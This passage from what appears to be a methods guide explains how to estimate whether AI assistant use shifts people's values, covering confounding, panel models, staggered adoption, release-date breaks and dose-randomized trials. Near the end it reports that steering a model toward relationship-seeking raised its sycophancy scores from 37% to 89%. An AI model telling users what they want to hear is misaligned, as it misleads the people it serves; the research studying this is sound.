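Researchers can easily miss such a warning in a small study. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of ten points in individual changes, the margin of error on the earlier difference is about two points either way. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with a true difference of 1.8 points, enough to explain the whole gradient. Researchers should therefore report the range of earlier differences that fits their data, not just that they found no significant difference.

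These methods also assume that people don't adjust their AI use as their values change. Someone who comes to value independence more during the study may use an assistant less or more as a result.

### Outcomes that AI should not affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the confounding trait would affect but the suspected cause should not. If heavier AI users differ on that outcome too, something other than AI is probably responsible.

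Hill used this reasoning in 1930, without using the name, to study whether dust harmed workers in the cardrooms of Lancashire cotton mills, where machines cleaned the raw cotton. Cardroom workers aged 30 to 60 had more than three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills. If they had simply been poorer or frailer, they should also have had more illness of other kinds, but their rates of non-respiratory illness were no different.

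Finding an equivalent for AI is harder because people talk to assistants about nearly everything. One candidate is a taste for unfamiliar food, provided that few participants ask an assistant what to eat. If restless people's scores for this taste rise by two points and other people's stay the same, researchers will find average changes of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 points at one, five and ten hours. That would reveal the confounding, but not its exact size. To remove it from the independence scores, researchers would have to multiply these figures by 1.5, a number they could know only if they already knew how restlessness affects both outcomes.

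Finding no link between AI use and a control outcome is reassuring only if the confounding trait would have affected that outcome. Blood type, for example, would show no link in any study, even one confounded by restlessness, because restlessness does not change it.

Researchers can also check whether use of a different tool shows the same gradient. Economists had found that workers who used computers earned more, but in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that German workers who used pens or pencils also earned considerably more. Since pencils were presumably not raising wages, the result cast doubt on the claim that computers were. If hours spent using spreadsheets predicted changes in values as well as hours spent using AI did, there would be similar reason to doubt that AI caused the changes.

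### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

After all these steps, some trait that nobody measured could still explain the gradient. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong it would have to be. When a trait adds the same amount to people's drift at every dose, the false difference it creates is:

false difference = difference in how common the trait is × extra drift among people who have it

In the restlessness example this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 3 = 1.8 points. Other combinations would produce the same 1.8-point difference between ten-hour and one-hour users:

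| How much more common the trait is among ten-hour users | Extra drift it must bring |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 18 points |
| 20 percentage points | 9 points |
| 40 percentage points | 4.5 points |
| 60 percentage points | 3 points |
| 100 percentage points | 1.8 points |

Researchers can judge whether such a trait is plausible by comparing it with traits they have measured. The averages that Bloom and Makridis report imply that Democrats make up about 65% of the frequent users in their sample and 57% of everyone else, a gap of about seven percentage points before rounding. If the gap between one-hour and ten-hour users were only that large, Democrats would have to have drifted about 25 points further than Republicans on a 100-point scale for party to explain the 1.8 points, which is hard to believe over four years. However, the party gap could be larger between people at the two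 ends of the range, because "everyone else" includes both non-users and occasional users.

Several hidden traits can also act together. Five separate traits, each 20 percentage points more common among heavy users and each adding two points of drift, would create a false difference of two points, though none of them could explain the gradient alone. Angrisani and colleagues list nine traits associated with AI use, so a sensitivity analysis that considers one missing trait at a time may overstate how robust a result is.

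## When values drive AI use

People's values may change first and lead them to use AI more or less, which is called *reverse causation*. For example, someone who has begun to care more about independence may start asking a chatbot for help instead of asking their family. If the chatbot then strengthens that value, and the person turns to it even more, there is *feedback* between the person's values and their use of AI.

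Feedback between values and AI use can enlarge a small change in use. Suppose each extra weekly hour of use raises a person's independence score by half a point, and each extra point raises their weekly use by 0.4 hours. If an employer's new subscription adds one hour, the score rises by 0.5 points, which adds 0.2 hours, then another 0.04 hours, and so on, for a total increase of 1.25 hours. If each extra point instead reduced use by 0.4 hours, the total increase would be about 0.83 hours.

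### What a single survey can show

Researchers have studied the direction of cause and effect mostly for loneliness, which is not a value but raises the same problem. Bükow (2025), in *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*, describes a survey of nearly 3,300 people in which those who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life often felt lonelier than those who did not. PsyPost describes a survey that linked social chatbot use with psychological distress in all six European countries studied, and with loneliness in four. Repeating a survey in more countries makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot use came before the distress or loneliness.

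Very different effects can produce the same correlation. The table assumes that all other influences on use and loneliness vary independently and by the same amount.

| Effect of use on loneliness | Effect of loneliness on use | Correlation in a single survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In the last row, chatbots make people less lonely, but lonely people seek them out so much that users are still lonelier than non-users. A survey gives researchers only one correlation, so they can't separate the two effects, however many people they ask.

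### A year of surveys on loneliness

Surveying the same people repeatedly at least shows which came first. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, *Psychological Science*, 2026). Participants reported how often they used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% used them this way (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026).

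Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. Greater emotional isolation predicted more social chatbot use four months later, and vice versa. On the broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

So whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the measure used. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to technology use affecting people's feelings of isolation more than their relatively stable self-image. This is plausible, but a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another don't prove that the two effects differ. If Dunn is right, a similar study of values might find little effect within a year,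 because basic values are presumably closer to a stable self-image than to a passing feeling.

The order of events is also less clear than the four-month gap between surveys suggests. Each survey asked about chatbot use and isolation over the same preceding four months, so someone who reported more of both could have felt isolated in the first month and turned to a chatbot in the third. If that isolation lasted until the next survey, chatbot use would seem to predict it, even though the isolation came first. Folk and Dunn did ask about major life events, and found that a breakup tended to precede lower social connection but not greater chatbot use. This makes breakups a less likely explanation for the link between chatbot use and isolation.

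Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If people whose loneliness and chatbot use rose together were more likely to drop out, the relationship would look weaker among the remaining participants than it really is. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

### A randomized trial with voluntary use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people were randomly assigned to one of nine combinations of chatbot and conversation type. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and the conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, and the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the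 chatbot and problematic use.

The assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The first version of the paper highlighted that participants were less lonely on average after the month, especially with the engaging voice. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether participants would have become less lonely without one.

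The random assignment does not rule out other explanations for the link between heavy use and loneliness, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but participants chose how many minutes to spend on it. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but half the people in every group are having a bad month that makes them four points lonelier. Those people talk to the chatbot for eight minutes a day, and everyone else talks to it for three. Randomization spreads the bad months evenly, so all nine groups end with the same average loneliness. Within each group, though, the heavier users end up four points lonelier than the lighter users.

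Fang and colleagues controlled for people's loneliness at the start of the trial. That helps if people were already lonely then, but in this example both kinds of user could have started with the same score because their bad months came later. The voluntary minutes also covered a narrow range, since participants averaged about five minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. To prevent people's circumstances from affecting how much they use AI, researchers have to assign use itself. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did this in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* and found that daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness.

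### The cross-lagged panel model

Psychologists usually analyze two-way relationships with the *cross-lagged panel model*. It predicts each measure from the earlier values of both. For AI use and a value score, its two equations are:

score now = a + s × earlier score + γ × earlier hours + error

hours now = k + p × earlier hours + δ × earlier score + error

Here s and p describe how much scores and hours persist from one survey to the next. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the difference in the next score that goes with one extra hour of use, among people with the same earlier score. The coefficient δ (delta) is the difference in later hours that goes with one extra point, among people with the same earlier hours. If γ is positive and δ is zero, researchers usually interpret this to mean that use affects values but not the reverse.

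*Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) describes a review of 270 studies of reciprocal relationships, in which more than 90% of the models were of this kind. But in 2015 Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman criticized the model for mixing stable differences between people with changes within the same person. A positive γ may mean only that people who usually score high also usually use AI more.

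This can happen even though the model controls for the earlier score. Suppose neither hours nor scores affect the other. Half the variance of each comes from people's usual levels, and half from fluctuations that disappear before the next survey. The usual levels correlate at 0.6. A person's scores in two surveys then correlate at 0.5, while scores and hours correlate at 0.3, whether they come from the same survey or not. With both measures in standard deviations, the model gives

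γ = (0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.16

and δ has the same value. The researcher would report that AI use and values reinforce each other, when neither does anything. The error arises because one earlier score is an imperfect guide to a person's usual score. Hours of use provide a further clue to it, so they help to predict the next score without affecting it.

Subtracting the earlier score, as in the difference-in-differences comparison, would remove the false link in this example. But subtraction fails when people turn to a chatbot during a bad month and then recover as they would have anyway, because their improvement will look like an effect of the chatbot.

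### Separating a person's usual level from changes

Hamaker and colleagues proposed the *random-intercept cross-lagged panel model*, which first divides each measurement into three parts:

score = average for everyone at that survey + person's usual difference from that average + temporary deviation

Hours of use have the same three parts. The model then applies the two cross-lagged equations only to the deviations. Its γ describes what tends to follow when a person uses AI more than they usually do, so stable differences between people can't produce a nonzero γ, and in the example above it would be zero.

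The two models often give different results on real data. *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers* applied both models to personal growth initiative (people's efforts to improve themselves) and resilience. The ordinary model gave cross-lagged coefficients of 0.14 to 0.18. In the random-intercept model, they fell to 0.07 to 0.11, and those between the second and third surveys were no longer statistically significant.

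Usami compared the models using six surveys of 4,671 adolescents in Minnesota about how much smoking they thought they saw in films and how much they smoked themselves. The cross-lagged coefficients differed between the models in size, statistical significance and even sign. Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derives formulas for when this happens. Stable differences between people can create a coefficient where there is no relationship within people, cancel one that exists or reverse its direction.

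The choice matters more when stable differences make up more of the variance. In a study of Tokyo teenagers that Usami cites, stable differences accounted for about 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10, but 75% in body mass index. Values probably vary in stability too, so researchers should report the stable share of the variance for each value.

The random-intercept model still doesn't account for temporary confounders. A new job could increase someone's AI use this month and change their values next month. Unless the researchers had measured the job change, the model's estimate of AI's effect would include that change in values. Usami therefore cautions that a within-person relationship isn't necessarily causal.

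A bigger difficulty for studies of value drift is that the model estimates AI's effect only from people whose use varies. If someone uses an assistant for ten hours a week throughout the study and this steadily changes their values, the model can't link the drift to AI because their use never departs from its usual level. It can therefore miss the slow effects that interest researchers most.

### When past values affect later use

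Researchers may want to know the effect of a whole history of use, such as two years of heavy use compared with two years of light use. Feedback makes this effect hard to measure because the values people report halfway through are both a result of their earlier use and a cause of their later use.

A hypothetical survey scores the values of 800 people three times, a year apart. Everyone starts at 50. In the first year, 400 people use AI heavily and 400 use it lightly, purely by chance. By the second survey, 75% of the heavy users and 25% of the light users have had a lasting eight-point shift in values. In the second year, 75% of the people whose values have shifted use AI heavily, compared with 25% of the others. Heavy use in the second year adds two points.

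The true effect of heavy use in both years is six points. Heavy use in the first year adds 50 percentage points to the share of people who shift, which raises the average by four points, and heavy use in the second year adds the other two. The table compares people whose use stayed the same in both years.

| | Light use in both years | Heavy use in both years |
|---|---|---|
| People whose values had not shifted by the second survey | 225 | 25 |
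| People whose values had shifted | 25 | 225 |
| Average final score | 50.8 | 59.2 |
| Average final score after weighting | 52 | 58 |

The unadjusted gap of 8.4 points is too large because many people became or remained heavy users after their values had already shifted. The usual solution is to compare people with the same score in the second survey, but that reduces the gap to two points, which is too small. The second score already includes the four points that the first year of use added, so the comparison removes them.

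A *marginal structural model*, developed by the epidemiologist James Robins, solves this by applying the propensity-score weighting described earlier to second-year use, instead of holding the second score constant. Each person's weight is one divided by the probability of their second-year use, given their earlier use and values. Heavy users whose values had shifted get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, and those whose values had not shifted get 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. Among people who used AI heavily in both years, the 225 whose values had shifted then count as 300 and the 25 whose values had not shifted count as 100, the numbers there would have been if values had not influenced second-year use. The same calculation for light users gives a gap of six points, the true effect.

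With more possible doses, researchers can fit a curve to the weighted data. A simple version is

average final score = m + β × (hours in year 1 + hours in year 2)

where the left side is the average if everyone had that history of use, m is the average at zero hours, and β (beta) is the effect of each additional weekly hour in either year. The straight line is an assumption. Researchers could also replace the simple sum with the discounted cumulative dose described earlier.

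A study that uses a cumulative dose still needs this method. *Causal inference in longitudinal studies with history-restricted marginal structural models* (2007) criticizes adding up exposure over time and then assuming that only people's characteristics at the start confound it. Everyone in the example started at 50, so adjusting for the first score would leave the mistaken 8.4 points unchanged.

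*Estimate Time-Varying Exposure Effects via Ensemble Learning-based Marginal Structural Model* (2025) examines sleep and adolescents' cognitive development. Its model for predicting exposure includes past cognitive scores because these can affect later results. In a study of AI, researchers would include each person's past value scores in the model that predicts their hours of AI use.

Weighting can't correct for unmeasured influences, including the stable traits that the random-intercept model removes. The weights also multiply from year to year, so someone whose use had a one-in-four probability in each of three successive years would count as 64 people.

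### How many surveys and how far apart

The ordinary cross-lagged model needs at least two surveys, and the random-intercept version needs at least three. In the review that Usami describes, 39% of studies had only two surveys, too few for the random-intercept version. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that results can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. A related model that also allows for measurement error needs at least four, and may need about ten to give stable results.

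Cao shows that three surveys are enough when the effects stay constant over time and no deviation is permanent. A permanent deviation would look the same as a stable difference between people that existed before the study. This matters here because value drift may be permanent. Surveys from before people started using AI would help distinguish lasting changes from earlier differences.

The gap between surveys also affects the size of γ. Suppose values have no effect on use, each extra weekly hour of AI use raises the next month's score by 0.1 points, and 80% of any deviation in hours or scores remains a month later. For a gap of n months, γ is then n × 0.1 × 0.8^(n − 1).

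| Gap between surveys | γ |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.10 |
| 4 months | 0.20 |
| 12 months | 0.10 |
| 24 months | 0.01 |

As the time between questionnaires increases, the coefficient grows at first because people who use AI more this month tend to keep doing so for a while. It then shrinks as the extra use and its effects fade. Research teams studying the same process could therefore report a small effect, one twice as large or almost none, depending on how far apart they sent their questionnaires. Researchers should compare coefficients only between studies with similar gaps, or convert them to a common period first.

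Feedback is another reason to avoid long gaps between surveys. In a year, someone could turn to a chatbot because they felt lonely, become lonelier, and turn to it more, and this cycle could repeat several times. Much of the relationship between loneliness and chatbot use would then appear as a correlation within the same survey, where it is unclear which causes the other.

A sensible design would combine several surveys a few weeks apart with others spread over years. The closely spaced surveys could show whether values or AI use changes first, and the later ones could show whether the change lasts. Dated chat histories would make the order clearer, because researchers could separate hours of use before each survey from hours after it.

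## Using adoption date as the dose

People started using AI assistants at different times. Someone who began in 2025 was not yet a user in 2024, so their 2024 answers help show how people's values were changing without an assistant. In what economists call *staggered adoption*, people start at different dates and count as exposed from then on. Callaway and Tsyawo (2023) point out in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* that this definition also covers one-off events with lasting effects, such as a hospital stay. By the same reasoning, someone who tried a chatbot and gave it up can still count as exposed.

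### Late starters as temporary controls

Suppose AI raises every user's independence score by one point a year, and nothing else changes it. Early adopters start in January 2023 and late adopters in January 2025. A survey takes place every January, just before anyone new starts.

| Average score in January | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Late adopters | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 |

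From 2023 to 2025, the early adopters' scores rise by two points and the late adopters' scores don't change, so the estimate is two points, which is the true effect of two years of use. The estimate relies on parallel trends between the two groups and on *no anticipation*, the assumption that starting to use AI in the future does not affect a person's values now.

Once the late adopters start, the study has no group without an assistant to use as a comparison. Callaway and Tsyawo therefore drop every period after the last group has started. In the example, that means discarding the 2026 survey. The early adopters have used an assistant for three years by then, but researchers can measure the effect of only the first two. They can't measure the effect on late adopters at all. The late adopters may also have had indirect exposure before 2025, and the comparison would miss any effect of indirect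 exposure that both groups shared.

### A comparison that gives zero

A researcher who keeps the 2026 survey might use the early adopters as controls for the late adopters' first year. Both groups' scores rose by one point that year, so the estimated effect is 1 − 1 = 0, even though AI caused both increases.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, derive what this kind of "forbidden comparison" measures:

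estimate = effect on late adopters − growth in the effect on early adopters

In the example, the estimate is 1 − (3 − 2) = 0. If the effect on early adopters had grown by two points that year, the estimate would be −1.

The comparison would work if AI had its whole effect as soon as a person started using it. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, call this assumption *invariance to history*, meaning that the effect depends on whether a person has started but not on how long ago. They consider it very strong in general. It is even harder to justify for value drift, because it rules out the gradual change researchers are looking for.

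The usual two-way fixed-effects regression mixes valid comparisons with forbidden ones. With exposure coded as yes or no, the four surveys above give a coefficient of 0.5 points. The true effects on users at the time of each survey are 1, 2 and 3 points for early adopters and 1 point for late adopters, an average of 1.75. The regression combines them as

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

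so the early adopters' effect after three years gets a negative weight, as the light users' effect did in the regression on hours of use.

Current estimators leave out the forbidden comparisons. One approach takes each *cohort*, a group of people who adopted AI at the same time, and measures how much their values have changed since just before they adopted it. It subtracts the change among people who have not yet adopted AI, then averages the results across cohorts and dates with weights that are never negative. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) notes that some versions use only people who never adopt as controls, but in a study of AI those people would be few and unusual.

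The other main approach, *imputation*, estimates person and period effects using only surveys taken before people adopted AI. It then predicts what each user would have scored without AI and subtracts that from their actual score. In the example, both approaches correctly estimate an effect of one point after one year and two points after two, and neither produces an estimate for 2026.

The choice of estimator matters more in some fields than in others. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated results from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with the averaging approach and 12.0% with imputation, but only 3.9% and 2.8% had both a sign change and a significant difference between the old and new estimates. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*,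 repeated the test on business research and found sign changes in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. Disagreement was more common in studies without a group that never adopted, and studies of AI users will often lack one. The newer methods are also less precise. In Hull's sample, their standard errors were on average 40% larger with averaging and 9% larger with imputation.

### Adoption date, time since adoption and calendar date

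Someone who started in January 2023 has three years of *time since adoption* by January 2026. Their *accumulated use* could be 20 hours or 2,000. Researchers can separate accumulated use from the other measures because people who start on the same day use AI by different amounts. They can't do the same for time since adoption, because

time since adoption = calendar date − adoption date

and any two of these determine the third. Among people surveyed on the same day, those with longer use also started earlier. Following one cohort holds the adoption date constant, but its members gain experience only as the calendar moves on.

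Suppose researchers survey only current users, and the average score is always 50 plus the number of years of use. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Effect of each year of use | Other change per calendar year | Difference for each year later that people started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI matters | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| AI does nothing | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| AI matters twice as much | +2 | −1 | +1 |

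A larger sample would not resolve the ambiguity. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) shows that it usually affects only the straight-line part of a trend, so researchers could still detect a sudden jump after adoption or a levelling off. Unfortunately, it does affect steady drift, because steady drift follows a straight line.

Surveys from before adoption don't remove the ambiguity by themselves. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* gives an example in which two groups' outcomes rise steadily both before and after treatment begins. The rise could be an ordinary trend, or the groups could have begun responding before treatment. Researchers can exclude the second explanation only by assuming that groups don't respond early (the no-anticipation assumption).

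Every way of separating the three dates therefore assumes something extra:

| Solution | Extra assumption |
|---|---|
| Attribute all of a cohort's change to its use | Values would not have changed without AI |
| Compare cohorts on the same date | People's adoption dates are as good as random |
| Use people who have not started yet to estimate the calendar trend | Parallel trends and no anticipation |
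| Record only whether people have started | Invariance to history |
| Use accumulated use instead of time since adoption | Only the amount of use matters, and people who use AI more would otherwise have changed like those who use it less |

Comparing adopters with people who have not started using AI yet seems the most defensible option when surveys from before adoption exist. It can still fail if people start using AI because their values have just changed, which is the reverse causation described earlier.

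Researchers can combine this approach with a record of how much people used AI. In *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) compare people whose dose has changed with people who began at the same dose and have not changed yet. They plot both the estimated effect and the average dose against time since the first change. Suppose one new user spends four hours a week with an assistant in the first year and one hour in the second, while another spends two hours and then three. The estimated effect after two years is then that of an average of three hours a week in the first year and two in the second, and it might be quite different for people with another pattern of use.

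This method can change conclusions about whether an effect fades or grows. An earlier study of US banking deregulation found an effect on credit that soon disappeared. When de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille reanalysed the data, the effect started small and grew.

### Early adopters and early models

Early adopters differ from late adopters in many of the same ways that heavy users differ from light users, and only early adopters have long experience of AI. This can make an effect appear to grow over time. Suppose AI moves the 2023 cohort by two points in its first year, does not move the 2025 cohort, and has no further effect on either. If the two cohorts are equally large and the controls are people who start after January 2026, the average effect after one year is one point. The average effect after three years is two points, because only the 2023 cohort has used AI for that long. A graph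 of these averages would suggest that the effect doubled, but following the 2023 cohort alone would show that it stayed at two points.

Callaway and Tsyawo propose a method for cases in which a hidden trait makes early and late adopters change differently even without treatment. With one such trait, researchers need at least two surveys from before people adopted and at least two groups that have not started yet. If those groups differ in the trait, researchers can compare how they change to estimate how the trait's influence varies over time, then remove that influence from the users' results. The method allows some departures from parallel trends, but it requires more control groups, and AI studies have few.

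Each cohort also began with a different model, because OpenAI kept replacing the one behind ChatGPT. If the later cohort changed less in its first year, its members may have been harder to influence, or the newer model may have been less influential. The 2023 cohort spent its third year with 2025's models, so a more persuasive model could make the effect seem to grow with experience. Researchers could measure the effect correctly with the estimators described above and still not know which explanation was right.

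### Political comments after ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT became available on a single day, 30 November 2022. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used the previous year as the control. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit, and calculated

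estimated effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

with three months on either side of 30 November in both years. Subtracting the earlier winter removes seasonal patterns, but other events could still have made the two winters differ. The US midterm elections, for example, took place in November 2022.

Wang and colleagues gave each comment a political slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" is a more Democratic phrase and "gas prices" a more Republican one. The score measures vocabulary, so a person who dismisses complaints about gas prices may still score as conservative. The scores correlated positively but modestly with seven machine-learning measures of political leaning.

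After the launch, people who had leaned liberal in 2021 posted more liberal comments, and people who had leaned conservative posted more conservative ones. The shift was large enough to move the median person on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and toxic.

Wang and colleagues inferred AI assistance from signs such as longer comments, more passive verbs, more predictable wording and scores from a detector that OpenAI published in 2019. They did not observe who used ChatGPT. On average, the detector gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, although three of the study's four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. Its scores may reveal changes in writing style, but they are a poor guide to how many comments involved AI.

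Some of the polarization could also come from classifying people by their comments from June to November 2021, which include the "before" period of the control winter. Someone who happened to use more Democratic phrases than usual that autumn would count as liberal, then tend to return to their usual vocabulary. If this moved the liberal group's average slant from −0.04 to −0.03 in the first winter, and it stayed at −0.03 in the second, subtracting the first winter's change from the second's would give an estimated effect of 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, a false shift to the left. Conservatives would show a false shift to the right.

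This error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because a few comments are a poor guide to someone's usual slant. Wang and colleagues found most of the polarization among less active people and attribute this to greater reliance on AI. They also tested a false launch date six months earlier, which ideally would show no shift, but less active people shifted in the opposite direction. A similar test using the date of the midterms found no significant change.

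Wang and colleagues interpret their results as changes in what people posted rather than in what they believed. They also warn that ChatGPT's earliest users may have been unusually prone to polarization. The study therefore provides some evidence about political expression in the first three months, but very weak evidence of value drift.

### New models as breaks in exposure

When a company replaces a model, existing users suddenly receive different answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) used these changes to test whether AI narrows the range of ideas people express. The paper hypothesizes a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from those users.

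They analysed WildChat conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. It measured diversity as

D = 1 − log(average of N ÷ n) ÷ log N

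where N is the number of concepts in the tree and n is the number in the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. D is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a branch of a thousand, D would be 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues used a *regression kink design*, which tests whether the slope of a trend changes at a particular date. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three dates when the service switched to a new model version. Other measures gave mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 update. Over the longer term, value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5.

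Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. Later versions were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. In a separate analysis, as use increased, diversity fell among heavy users and rose among light users. The researchers suspect that people who found the chatbot unhelpful left, which would distort the pattern among light users.

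A break in the trend at a release date is useful because most other influences, such as rising prices or growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually and are unlikely to bend the trend that day. But a new version may attract different people or encourage users to try different tasks, and an unrelated event may happen at the same time. With only three switches, one coincidence could strongly affect the result, however many conversations the data contain. Researchers could check this by running the same test on dates without a release and counting how often the slope changes as much.

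Even a convincing break would show only the effect of replacing one version with another, not any influence the versions share. It also wouldn't confirm the feedback loop, because new versions differ in more than their training data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity fell. People may raise fewer subjects because they have learned what a chatbot is good for, not because their values have changed.

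To study values directly, researchers would have to survey the same users repeatedly before and after a release. If a new model changed people's values slowly, the trend in their answers would change slope rather than jump, and the change might take months to detect. By then the company might well have replaced the model again.

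## Experiments that assign the dose

Companies decide when to release models, and people decide how much to use them. In a randomized experiment, researchers decide each person's dose by lot. Suppose they assign 200 people to use an assistant for one hour a week, 200 for three hours and 200 for five. Restless, lonely and easily persuaded people should be about equally common in all three groups, even if nobody has measured those traits. If everyone uses the assigned amount, then apart from chance,

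average score of people assigned dose d = m(d)

When doses are assigned at random, the groups would have changed equally without AI, so parallel trends holds. They would also respond equally to the same dose, so strong parallel trends holds and there is no selection on responsiveness. Reverse causation can't explain a difference between the groups either, because the assignment doesn't depend on anyone's values.

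### What random assignment leaves open

Researchers still can't learn from this trial what the first hour of AI use does, because all three groups use AI for at least an hour. Adding a group assigned no hours would solve this only if its members also avoided AI outside the study.

Outside use also changes which doses the trial compares. If participants already use assistants for five hours a week, assigned doses of one, three and five hours become six, eight and ten. Some people may also cut back on their own use when researchers assign them more. Suppose the five-hour group ends up using AI for only two hours more than the one-hour group, and scores 0.8 points higher. Dividing by the assigned difference of four hours gives 0.2 points per hour, but dividing by the actual difference of two hours gives 0.4. Economists call the second figure an *instrumental variables* estimate. It assumes that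 the assignment affects scores only through hours of use, and it applies to the people whose use the assignment changed. Comparing people by the hours they actually used would reintroduce selection, as in Fang and colleagues' trial.

The same correction lets researchers encourage use instead of requiring it. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment with graded encouragements. Some young adults received only recommendations of creators to follow, some could earn an extra dollar per creator followed, and others could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' content. Offering quiz payments to participants who were recommended progressive-minded creators moved their policy attitudes to the left. Researchers could encourage AI use in similar steps.

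Short trials are a bigger obstacle to measuring value drift. Suppose each weekly hour of AI use raises independence scores by 0.1 points a year. A trial that adds five hours a week for three months would produce a difference of 0.125 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of ten points, researchers would need about 100,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

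### Steering intensity as a dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how *relationship-seeking* an assistant was instead of how long people used it. A relationship-seeking assistant expresses personality and emotion, claims lived experience, discloses things about itself and shows an interest in the user.

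A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length that represents a direction in the space of activations. Researchers add a multiple of it at one layer:

steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted it until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ (lambda) set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

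Writing five sets of instructions would have been a less reliable way to vary the dose, because users can get a model to depart from its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different conversational style, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the steering strength, λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

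Raising the dose made the model more sycophantic (more likely to tell users what they want to hear) as well as warmer. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Some of the effects of a relationship-seeking assistant could therefore come from its agreeing with people.

### What the four-week trial found

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who were to talk to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Of those who began the conversations, 91% reached the final session.

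The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
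| Seeing the assistant as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI actually is conscious | +4.9 |

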